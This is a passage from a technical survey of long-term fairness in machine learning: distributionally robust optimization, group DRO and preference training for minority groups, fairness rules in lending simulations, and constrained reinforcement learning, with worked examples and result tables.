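D(Q‖P) = E<sub>P</sub>[(*w* − 1)<sup>2</sup>].

All reweightings with a divergence of at most *r* form a *chi-squared ball* of radius *r*. For each model, some reweighting in the ball gives the highest average loss. DRO selects the model for which this worst-case loss is lowest.

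Minimizing the worst-case loss protects groups because focusing on one group is itself a reweighting, with that group's data counting for more and everyone else's for less. If the ball contains that reweighting, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the group's own loss. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of every group above a certain size, even if nobody knows who belongs to which group.

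The radius depends on α, the share of users in the smallest group that developers want to protect. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that (1/α − 1)<sup>2</sup> is enough, which is 16 for a group of 20%. A smaller radius would also work. No example can have a weight above 1/α, and the weights average 1, so

E<sub>P</sub>[(*w* − 1)<sup>2</sup>] = E<sub>P</sub>[*w*<sup>2</sup>] − 1 ≤ (1/α) × E<sub>P</sub>[*w*] − 1 = 1/α − 1.

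For a group that makes up 20% of users, the required radius is 4, and this is exact when the groups' data don't overlap. A fifth of the examples then have a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the squared differences from a weight of 1 average 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. By the same formula, a radius of 16 covers every group down to 1/17 of users, or about 6%. Developers who choose 16 to protect a fifth of their users therefore protect much smaller groups than they intended, probably making the model worse for everyone else.

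Developers don't have to search through the reweightings, because the worst-case loss equals

min<sub>η</sub> { √(1 + *r*) × √(E<sub>P</sub>[max(ℓ − η, 0)<sup>2</sup>]) + η }.

(Hashimoto and colleagues print √(1 + 2*r*), which doesn't match their definition of the divergence. Their value is larger, so the ceiling it gives is still valid but looser.) In this *dual form*, η is a threshold. Training ignores any loss ℓ below it and squares the excess of any loss above it. With a threshold of 1, for example, losses of 0.8, 1.5 and 3 count as 0, 0.25 and 4. The model therefore improves mainly on the examples it handles worst. Developers can tune η as a setting and minimize the squared excess with ordinary training software.

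In the two-number example from the retention model, suppose that 80% of users want +1 and 20% want −1. Average-loss training sets θ to 0.6, which gives the larger group a loss of 0.16 and the smaller group a loss of 2.56. DRO with a radius of 4 sets θ to 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. The average loss rises from 0.64 to 1, and only the larger group is worse off. But both groups now keep the same share of their members, and since equal numbers of newcomers join each group, the difference in size shrinks by 63% in every round.

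The protection weakens if the smaller group is already tiny. With the same radius, θ stays at 0 as long as the group makes up at least about 5% of users. At 1%, θ would be 0.58 and the group's loss about 2.5, still well below the 3.9 under average-loss training.

Hashimoto and colleagues also prove a condition under which a group stays large enough to protect. Suppose no group ever retains more than 90% of its members in a round, and a group with more than a fifth of users supplies half of all newcomers. Its share then stays above a fifth as long as it retains at least 75% of its members. If it supplies only a quarter of newcomers, it must retain 87.5%, and the guarantee does not cover a group that supplies less than a fifth of them. DRO makes a group more likely to retain enough members but can't ensure it, because even the best available model may serve the group too badly. Hashimoto and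 colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify.

### Two tests with shrinking groups

The first test is the simulated classification task in which random fluctuations made two equal groups unequal. A classifier sorts points into two classes, and each group's points form a separate cluster. One dividing line works well for both groups, but the best line for either group classifies only half of the other group's points correctly. In each round, 1,000 newcomers join each group, and each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate.

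With average-loss training, accuracy for one of the groups collapsed after about 300 rounds in most of the ten runs. With DRO, tuned for a smallest group of 20%, it stayed at about 80%. Even when a group made up only 1% of the data, DRO kept its accuracy at 75%. The task favours DRO because a good compromise exists, unlike in the two-number example. The collapse is also slow, since 300 rounds would take 25 years with monthly retraining, though only ten months with daily retraining.

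The second test used real people's opinions of an autocomplete system, which suggests the next word as someone types. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, each automatically labeled as African American English or Standard American English. They trained ten models, one with average loss and one with DRO at each of five shares of African American English, from 10% to 90%.

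Hashimoto and colleagues then recruited 1,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects with help from one of the ten systems, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers treated the share who said yes as the retention rate. They estimated satisfaction and retention for mixes between the five they had tested, and used the retention model to simulate how the user population would change.

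In the simulation, DRO raised median satisfaction among users of African American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and their retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while satisfaction and retention among users of Standard American English fell slightly. If arrivals and these retention rates stayed constant, the number of African American English users would eventually be twice as high with DRO as without it, because DRO halves the share who leave each round from 0.30 to 0.15.

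Under DRO, the minority group was more satisfied than the majority. Participants' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. The training loss does not measure satisfaction, so lowering the worst prediction errors does not necessarily make the groups equally satisfied.

This study provides stronger evidence that DRO improves suggestions for a minority dialect than that it keeps speakers from leaving. The researchers assigned the dialects, so many of the people who retyped African American English may not have spoken it. If they didn't, their answers to a question about their own writing were about another dialect. Nobody left or returned during the study, and the simulation kept the number of tweets constant, so a shrinking group changed the mix of training data but not its total amount.

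### Outliers and loose bounds

Some of the examples a model handles worst are mistakes, and others may come from attackers. Suppose 99 of 100 users want a setting of 0, the other is an attacker who reports 10, and the loss is squared distance. Average-loss training sets θ to 0.1. DRO with a radius of 4 can raise the attacker's share of the weight from 1% to 21%, which moves θ to 2.1, and a radius of 16 would move it to 4.1. Classical robust statistics discards extreme examples for this reason, but discarding them could also remove a minority group. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can be fair to unknown groups and resist bad data.

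A second objection is that DRO may protect the wrong people. A speech recognizer might work well for most native speakers but fail for those who call from noisy trains. Without group labels, DRO may concentrate on the calls from trains even if non-native speakers have a higher average error. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups known to have faced discrimination.

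The ceiling can also be too loose to be useful. Hashimoto and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2018), who showed that when each example is either right or wrong, the worst reweighting can put all its weight on errors. If the average error is *e*, the worst case is *e* + √(*r* × *e* × (1 − *e*)), up to a maximum of 100%. The worst case depends only on *e*, so the model with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst case, and DRO gives no reason to choose a different one.

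In the hypothetical speech service, a change to the model lowered average error from 6% to 5.9% but raised error for non-native speakers from 15% to 23%. Non-native speakers make up a tenth of users, so the tighter formula gives a radius of 9. If developers count each word as right or wrong, the worst case falls from 77.2% to 76.6%, and under DRO they would accept the change. If they instead use each speaker's error rate as the loss, and all speakers in a group have the same rate, the worst case rises from 15% to 23%, and they would reject it. The choice of loss can therefore matter as much as the decision to use DRO. In their classification test, Hashimoto and colleagues avoided the problem by training on a graded loss, which also measures how confidently the model was wrong.

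### Group DRO and networks that fit everything

Group labels reduce the problems caused by outliers and attackers. In *group DRO*, developers define groups in advance and minimize the highest average loss among them, so training can shift weight between groups but not towards individual outliers. An attacker's data affect training only through a group's average, although attackers could still do harm by pretending to belong to a very small group.

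In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested group DRO on large neural networks. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it when the model does badly on an example from that group, so the next updates to the model count that group's examples more. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training, and the model doesn't need a person's group as input once it is in use.

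The method mostly failed at first because a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, leaving no worst-served group to improve. In a test on photographs of celebrities, networks had to tell blond hair from dark. Networks trained to minimize average loss correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs in every group, but only 41% of new photographs of blond men. Networks trained with group DRO also scored 41% on the new photographs of blond men. DRO without labels would have the same problem, because no training example would have a loss above the threshold.

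Sagawa and colleagues solved this by stopping training early or penalizing large parameters much more than usual, which kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. The network then had to make some errors in training, and group DRO could affect which groups those errors fell in. The table compares the best-tuned version of each method on new data. The bird task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the language task is to decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. "Equal sampling" means drawing the same number of training examples from each group.

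| Task | Smallest group in training | Measure | Average-loss training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 waterbirds on land | Average accuracy | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| | | Worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 1,387 blond men | Average accuracy | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| | | Worst-group accuracy | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentences | 1,521 supporting pairs with words such as "never" | Average accuracy | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
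| | | Worst-group accuracy | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the bird task, that drop more than doubled the average error, from 3.0% to 6.5%. Equal sampling achieved most of the worst-group gain on the two image tasks but slightly reduced worst-group accuracy on the sentence task. Some groups are harder to learn than others, so equal representation in training does not produce equal accuracy.

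*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same pattern with people's preferences. The study simulated two groups that differed in size, in the preferences they expressed, or in both. When only size differed, giving the smaller group's data more weight worked almost as well as training for the worst-served group. When the groups were the same size but one group's preferences were harder to learn, this weighting had no effect, but training for the worst-served group still helped.

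### Preference training for language models

Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward model for each group instead of averaging everyone's preferences into one. Their algorithm does not need group labels. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In each round of language model training, the algorithm then finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to serve that group better.

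In the earlier example with 80 users who prefer reply A and 20 who prefer reply B, training with a single reward model and a penalty strength of 0.5 gave the majority its preferred reply 94% of the time and the minority 6%. If both groups care equally about the choice, MaxMin-RLHF would give each reply half the time. The split would stay the same if half of the minority left, so departures would no longer make the service worse for those who stayed. But the chance that a randomly chosen user gets the preferred reply would fall from 76% to 50%. A utilitarian would object to that drop, and more strongly if the minority had only two members, because the chatbot would still split its replies equally.

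The loss is smaller when one reply can satisfy both groups. In the film-review experiment, MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and brief. Chakraborty and colleagues also tuned a larger model, Tulu2-7B, on the preferences of two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. GPT-4 then judged how often the tuned model's answers suited each group's tastes better than the original model's. The table shows the results for one of three pairs of groups.

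| Training | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, ten times as many users in the first group | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where the second group gained eight points and the first lost nothing. In another pair, the second group gained only two points. The test used 50 prompts, so a few different judgments could change these results noticeably. *MPO* (2025) criticizes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable to train and computationally demanding, since it requires several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and proposes an alternative that needs less computation.

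Ramesh and colleagues train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without separate reward models. Their method gives more weight to groups with high accumulated loss and includes each person's group in the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. They tested it on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's small Gemma-2B model. The model learned to prefer each country's most popular answer to another answer chosen at random.

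The method lowered the loss of the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan, which had supplied more data than India or China. The original model was already worse at predicting their answers, so their higher loss was not caused by a shortage of data in this final stage of training. Using each country's most popular answer also hides minorities within it. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-served group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances the two aims.

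### Personalized methods

Personalization could reduce the conflict between groups by giving different people different answers. But Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *PAFO* that even personalized reward models predicted rare preferences less accurately than common ones. To address this, they train a reward model on everyone's data, then make a specialist copy for each minority group by training it further on that group's data. A final model learns to reproduce the judgments of the appropriate specialist for each user. It needs group labels during training, but in use it relies on the user's account and past choices instead.

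The table gives the accuracy of several reward models on two sets of preference data, where guessing would score 50%. "Minority" here means people with uncommon preferences, not a demographic group. P-RLHF is an earlier personalized method.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
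| Standard training with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On the DSP data, the standard model did worse than guessing for the minority, presumably because it predicted the majority's choice even where the minority disagreed. PAFO more than doubled the minority's accuracy with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority. The majority's accuracy on DSP did not rise, although Zhao and colleagues describe their method as improving results for both groups. Simpler methods also achieved most of the minority's gain. Reweighting came within two points of PAFO on both data sets, although on DSP it lowered the majority's accuracy by more than two points.

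In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026) change the reinforcement learning step instead. In the standard method, group relative policy optimization, a model writes a set of replies to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the set's average. The "group" is this set of replies, not a group of people. Wang and colleagues compare each score with the past average for users with similar preferences, then divide the difference by the usual spread of those users' scores. A reply that scores 0.4 then counts as a success for people whose replies usually score 0.3, but as a failure for people whose replies usually score 0.8.

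In one test on real demographic data, they sorted 6,040 MovieLens users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, and trained a model to pick the next film each person watched from four options. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.7%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters narrowed from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Elsewhere, the paper gives 63.8% and 65.8% for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Another personalized method was almost as accurate overall, at 75.3%, but nearly doubled the gap, to 23.2 points, which shows that personalization can raise average accuracy while leaving some groups further behind.

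The results also depended on how people were clustered. With 20 clusters the gap fell to 6.9 points, but with 50 it rose to 26.9, probably because some clusters had too few people. When the researchers assigned people to clusters at random, almost all of the accuracy gain disappeared and the gap widened to 18.4 points. They do not report whether the largest clusters lost accuracy.

In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) try to predict who is dissatisfied. Their data consist of 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which people gave the help they received one to five stars. They put a person in the majority if more than 60% of that person's ratings were four or five stars, and in the minority otherwise. The minority are thus the less satisfied people, who may be the most likely to leave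 a real service.

Their system sorts users into two clusters and trains a separate model for each. They measured its predictions with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are correct, and is 1 for perfect predictions. In their best configuration, the score for detecting low satisfaction rose from 0.29 to 0.80 in the minority but fell from 0.21 to 0.08 in the majority. The score for detecting high satisfaction in the minority also fell, from 0.53 to 0.46. Since the minority is by definition dissatisfied, some of the improvement may come from predicting low ratings for that cluster. Adding reinforcement learning with a separate reference model for each cluster beat standard reinforcement learning in two of three comparisons and did slightly worse in the third. The system only predicts ratings, so it could help developers notice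 dissatisfied users but wouldn't by itself improve the replies those users get.

### What departures would change

All of these results for language models come from fixed data sets, so no group could shrink between rounds as users left. Only the two tests by Hashimoto and colleagues followed groups over several rounds with users leaving, and both simulated the departures. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) brings DRO into the theory of performative prediction.

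Departures could especially weaken personalized methods. PAFO relies on a user's past choices, but a badly served group may come to consist mostly of newcomers, who have none. Clusters based on age or occupation would work for newcomers who supplied those details, but Wang and colleagues assume that the clusters and their preferences stay the same. If the most dissatisfied members of a cluster left, its average score would rise even though the service had not improved. Training would then score replies by the tastes of those who stayed.

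Extra weight also can't replace missing examples. In the bird task, the smallest group had only 56 training examples. Under group DRO with a strong penalty on large parameters, accuracy for that group was 15.4 percentage points lower on new pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues partly corrected this by adding C/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's number of examples and C is a constant that developers tune. This makes the loss count more for smaller groups. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse. A service whose minority keeps shrinking would need a larger correction each time it retrained, and would have fewer examples to base it on.

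## Fairness rules for one round and for the long run

DRO changes what training minimizes. Another approach still minimizes average loss but adds a rule that the model must treat groups equally by some measure. Most of these rules apply to one round at a time. They don't necessarily keep a group from shrinking, and some can make it shrink.

### Three rules that can conflict

The standard fairness rules concern yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Suppose a lender gets 100 applications from group A, where 60 people would repay, and 100 from group B, where 40 would. It approves 54 of the 60 in A and 36 of the 40 in B, along with six people from each group who would default.

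- *Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires the same share of approvals in each group. The lender breaks this rule, since it approves 60% of A and 42% of B.
- *Equal opportunity* requires the same share of approvals among people who qualify. The lender satisfies this rule, with 90% in both groups.
- *Equalized loss* requires the same average error in each group. The lender breaks this rule too. It makes 12 mistakes in A (six good borrowers rejected and six bad ones approved) and 10 in B.

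Whether a rule keeps the mix of users steady depends on why people leave. The lender's rule satisfies equal opportunity, but it rejects 58% of group B and 40% of group A. B loses members faster if people leave because they are rejected, while A loses members slightly faster if they leave because of mistakes.

### Why the mix can drift under a fairness rule

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) adds fairness rules to the retention model of Hashimoto and colleagues. In each round, developers choose a cut-off score for each group to minimize average loss over current users while obeying the rule. The study covers statistical parity, equalized loss, a single cut-off for everyone, and a version of equal opportunity that equalizes approval rates among people who don't qualify.

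Zhang and colleagues prove that the mix of groups in the population drifts in one direction if a larger share for one group always raises that group's retention and lowers the other's. If the population starts small and its mix matches that of the arrivals, the group with higher retention in the first round gains share in every later round. They show that this happens under every rule they studied except equalized loss, if retention depends on accuracy and the groups' scores meet certain technical conditions.

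A fairness rule such as statistical parity can create the feedback. A lender free to set each group's cut-off separately would choose the one with the fewest errors for that group, whatever the mix of applicants. Under statistical parity, raising one cut-off means raising the other. The lender then has to compromise, and training to minimize average loss gives the larger group more influence over the result.

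The mix eventually settles at

N<sub>A</sub>/N<sub>B</sub> = (b<sub>A</sub>/b<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − ν<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − ν<sub>A</sub>),

where N is a group's size, b is its number of arrivals per round and ν is its final retention rate. As before, each group settles where departures equal arrivals. With equal arrivals and retention of 90% and 80%, the groups settle at 0.2/0.1, or 2 to 1. The same gap of ten percentage points produces a ratio of 11 to 1 if retention is 99% and 89%, but only 1.2 to 1 if it is 50% and 40%. A service that keeps nearly everyone is therefore the most sensitive to small differences in retention.

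Zhang and colleagues warn that a group may disappear. Under this model's formula, that can happen only if the other group keeps every member. They also note that both groups keep growing in number in this model, so a group shrinks only as a share of the total.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, each group's retention rate was 1 minus its error rate. Group B came to dominate under every rule except equalized loss, even when more newcomers joined group A. Under equalized loss, each group's share of users matched its share of arrivals. The drift was stronger when developers had to learn the cut-offs from the users who remained, because the shrinking group supplied too few examples. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on US census records to predict people's incomes, but those records don't show who leaves, so they had to assume a retention function there too.

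Equalizing loss preserves a group's share of users but doesn't necessarily help anyone in it. In the hypothetical speech service, error rates of 5% for native speakers and 15% for non-native speakers lead to groups of 900 and 33. If 15% is the best the recognizer can do for non-native speakers, the only way to equalize error is to raise the native rate to 15%. Native retention then falls to 85%, and the native group settles at 300. The non-native share rises from 3.6% to 10%, but the group still has only 33 people and their service is no better.

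### Choosing a rule from the reasons people leave

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule must equalize whatever makes people leave. They propose that developers use a model of users' reactions to calculate where the two groups would settle under each pair of cut-offs. Developers would then discard pairs that don't lead to a stable mix and choose those whose final mix is closest to the mix of arrivals.

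The method can also handle newcomers who react to quality. Suppose a share *j* of a group's potential newcomers join and a share ν of its members stay. The groups keep their original proportions if *j*/(1 − ν) is the same for both. For example, the proportions hold if 80% join and 80% stay in one group while 40% join and 90% stay in the other, since 0.8/0.2 and 0.4/0.1 both equal 4.

In a simulation of this method, the mix was uneven in the early rounds even with well-chosen cut-offs, because the calculation covers only the final mix. The method also treats the mix of potential newcomers as the right target, so if a service's reputation has already discouraged one group from joining, it would preserve that imbalance.

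### When equal treatment now does harm later

A fairness rule can also change people's circumstances. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Liu, Dean and colleagues, studies this in lending. In its model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, and the bank loses more on a default than it earns in interest on a repaid loan.

Suppose repayment raises a score by 50 points and default lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank gains 1 unit from repayment and loses 4 from default, it expects to profit only when that chance is above 80%. A rule that makes the bank lend to people with a 75% chance of repaying costs it money on average but raises their scores by an average of 12.5 points. If the rule makes it lend to people with a 50% chance, they get the loans they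 asked for, but their scores fall by an average of 25 points.

The central result is that requiring statistical parity or equal opportunity can leave a disadvantaged group's scores stagnant or lower them, sometimes leaving the group worse off than pure profit-seeking would. As Jabbari and Wang (2026) summarize it in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, a profit-seeking bank at least does not cause stagnation, though it may not close the gap. This comparison assumes that banks are more cautious than borrowers' interests require. A lender that profited from loans likely to default could do much more harm.

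The delayed-impact model covers only one step. In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) simulated many rounds using Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a toolkit for building such simulations. They found that single-step analysis did not predict the long-run result, even with only two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. A lender that followed equal opportunity in each round harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a lender that maximized profit did not.

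### When unfairness seems to fall because people have left

Departures can also make a fairness measure misleading. Suppose a lender approves 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Everyone it rejects leaves, and everyone else applies again. If the lender makes the same decisions in the next round, it approves all 80 applicants from A and all 60 from B. The gap is now zero, although the lender treats nobody better than before. This is *survivorship bias*, an error that comes from studying only the people who remain.

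In the 2026 workshop paper *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated a lender over five rounds. Each applicant can see the decisions on ten contacts, eight of them from the applicant's own group. Rejected applicants who could not have repaid leave. Those who could have repaid leave if the lender also rejected them in the previous round, or if they see it rejecting their own group more often than the other.

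In the table, unfairness measures how far the groups' outcomes have diverged, where 0 is perfectly fair. *Long-term counterfactual fairness* requires that a person's chance of approval at a chosen future round would be the same if they belonged to the other group.

| Rule | Accuracy, round 5 | Unfairness, round 5 | Applicants remaining, round 5 | Retention gap, round 2 | Retention gap, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
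| None | 73.4% | 0.244 | 15.0% | 26.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Equal opportunity | 69.0% | 0.329 | 22.4% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Statistical parity | 68.5% | 0.610 | 18.0% | 9.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 68.3% | 0.053 | 24.2% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

In the simulation without a fairness rule, unfairness appeared lower when people could leave than when nobody could, because the departures hid part of it. With departures, it still rose from 0.096 to 0.244 over the five rounds.

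The retention gap is also misleading. With no rule, it almost halved in percentage points between the second and fifth rounds, but only because so few people from either group were left. If the groups started equal in size, about 57% of the disadvantaged group and 84% of the other remained in round 2, compared with 8% and 22% in round 5. Members of the disadvantaged group therefore went from being about two-thirds as likely to remain as the others to about one-third as likely.

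Statistical parity overcorrected, which made the other group leave faster, and it produced the most unfairness. The counterfactual rule did best on both fairness and retention, but it comes from the same earlier work as the unfairness measure, so the measure may favour it. The rule also needs a causal model of how decisions change applicants, which is much easier to supply in a simulation than in a real bank.

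### Constraints that cover many rounds

Reinforcement learning can include fairness over time in the problem it solves. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each action produces a reward *r* and also a cost *c*, such as the gap between two groups. The learner looks for the policy that maximizes

E[Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup>r<sub>t</sub>] subject to E[Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup>c<sub>t</sub>] ≤ d,

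where γ discounts later rounds and *d* is the largest total cost the designers accept.

A constraint could have protected the smaller group in the earlier example of models M and F. With 20 newcomers from group B in each round, a planner chose M, which settles at 1,050 users but keeps only 60% of group B each round. If the designers had required every group to keep at least 80% of its members, the planner would have had to choose F, which keeps 90% of group B but settles at 867 users, about 17% fewer than M.

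If the constraint only requires group B's retention to average 80%, the planner could deploy F in two rounds out of three and M in the third, and each round of M would still drive away 40% of the group. A constraint on every round prevents this but leaves the planner less freedom to accept a temporary gap for a better result later.

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, point out further weaknesses. Standard algorithms for constrained problems guarantee low violations only on average and after unlimited training. They can also take much longer to train than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the resulting policy may still break the constraint often. Yu and colleagues therefore modified an ordinary algorithm, proximal policy optimization. Their version, POCAR, repeats these steps:

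1. Run the current policy in a simulator. Record each state, action and reward, along with the fairness gap before the action (Δ<sub>t</sub>) and after it (Δ<sub>t+1</sub>).
2. Estimate each action's *advantage* A<sub>t</sub>, meaning how much more reward it leads to over time than the policy's average from the same state.
3. Subtract penalties from the advantage if the gap exceeds a tolerance ω.
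4. Make actions with a higher adjusted advantage more likely, but limit how far the policy can move in one update.
5. Update the network that estimates future rewards, then collect new data.

When the gap exceeds ω, the adjusted advantage in step 3 is

β<sub>0</sub>A<sub>t</sub> − β<sub>1</sub>(Δ<sub>t</sub> − ω) − β<sub>2</sub> max(0, Δ<sub>t+1</sub> − Δ<sub>t</sub>).

Suppose all three weights are 1, the tolerance is 0.05, the gap is 0.12, and an action has an advantage of 0.10. If the action widens the gap to 0.15, its adjusted advantage is 0.10 − 0.07 − 0.03 = 0. If it leaves the gap unchanged or narrows it, the adjusted advantage is 0.03.

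The first penalty depends on the gap before the action, so it is the same for every action available then. Only the second penalty varies by action, and it penalizes widening the gap but doesn't favor a larger reduction over a smaller one. Yu and colleagues criticize methods that add a fixed fairness penalty to the reward because the weight is hard to justify, but POCAR also requires choosing weights and a tolerance.

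In simulations of loan approval, vaccine distribution and the assignment of inspectors to sites where incidents occur, POCAR reportedly found policies with higher total benefit and smaller fairness violations than rules designed by people. None of the simulations models users deciding whether to keep using a service.

In 2023, Yin and colleagues developed another reinforcement learning method for long-term fairness. According to *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025), Yin and colleagues showed that long-term fairness may require giving up short-term gains. They also derived probabilistic bounds on the total loss and total fairness violation.

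### Long-run constraints in recommenders

A recommender can be fair in every round and still be unfair over time. Suppose each list of four items must contain two from popular creators and two from less popular ones. A recommender that always picks the same two items from less popular creators satisfies the rule every time but never shows any other item from a less popular creator. *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* (2023) attributes this problem to algorithms that do not account for past exposure.

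*A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (2023) gives the example of an item that still gets exposure under a requirement set when it was popular, even though it no longer is. *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (2021), by Ge and colleagues, addresses changes in popularity with a constrained Markov decision process. The recommender learns to maximize its reward while keeping exposure fair between groups of items, and items move between groups as their popularity changes. In experiments on several real data sets, the method outperformed the alternatives on recommendation quality and on both short-term and long-term fairness.

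This constraint protects items and, indirectly, the people who make them, but it doesn't require the recommender to serve different groups of users equally well. For example, a list with the right share of less popular items could still contain nothing that older listeners want.

### Separating the policy's effect from everything else

A gap between groups may come from the system's decisions or from conditions outside its control. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) therefore proposes measuring separately whether the environment affects groups in the same way. Lear and Zhang divide a long-run gap into three parts. They measure how much people's qualifications, such as credit scores, improve under a policy, then compare this with two hypothetical cases. In the first, the system rejects everyone. In the second, people move between scores as they do under the real policy, but the calculation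 counts only the immediate gains they would have made if the system had rejected them.

Suppose average scores rise by 30 points in group A and 10 in group B. The table uses invented figures to show how their method could break down the 20-point difference in gains.

| Source of the gain | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect of approvals | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Delayed effect, through the scores people reach | 6 | 2 | 4 |
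| Changes that would happen without any approvals | 8 | −2 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Here, half of the gap would exist even if the lender approved nobody. Lear and Zhang tested their method in a lending simulator with three settings. As expected, it left a smaller gap in qualification gains than three other algorithms, including POCAR, since only their method trained on this measure. Training reduced the immediate effect more than the delayed one.

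The same idea could help with departures. Teenagers left Pandora more often than adults, but most of those who left would have done so regardless of the number of ads. A constraint on the total gap in retention would make the service responsible for all of that difference. The constraint could instead cover only the part of the gap that the service's own decisions caused.

### When the system sees outcomes only for people it accepts

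Fairness measures often depend on information the system never gets. A lender that checks equal opportunity needs to know how many of the people it rejected would have repaid. If it looks only at borrowers it approved, its approval rate among those who repaid is 100% in every group, so the measured gap between groups is always zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this measure can hide a large gap.

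Their algorithm, SELLF, builds on POCAR. It predicts whether rejected applicants would have repaid and uses the predictions to estimate the true gap. It also makes the policy more likely to accept some applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, so that the people it learns from resemble the people it rejects. The table shows the results of a lending simulation in which each lender started with 1,000 units of money. The last POCAR row shows how the algorithm could perform with outcome data for everyone.

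| Algorithm | True gap in equal opportunity | Final money |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| POCAR with all outcomes known | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

POCAR had almost no effect because the gap it could measure was always zero. SELLF nearly closed the true gap, but its profit was 246 units, about 60% less than the profit-seeking lender's 625. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm reached the target gap of 0.05, even with access to every outcome.

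The method assumes that anyone the system might reject had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. A lender can meet this assumption by approving some uncertain applicants, but a service can't do the same for users who have left, because it no longer has any decisions to make about them.

### When people react to the policy

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulator in which approvals affect who applies later. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on US census data. Members of a group apply more often as the group gets richer and receives more loans.

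The experiments compared a learner that ignores the population's reactions with one that accounts for how its policy changes the population. Each was trained to maximize profit alone, profit with equal opportunity, or profit with equal average wealth for men and women. For the fairness goals in the table, training maximized profit minus a multiplier times the gap between men and women on the chosen fairness measure. The algorithm raises the multiplier while the gap is too large and lowers it once the gap has closed.

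| Learner | Goal | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores reactions | Profit only | 1.09 | 3,138 |
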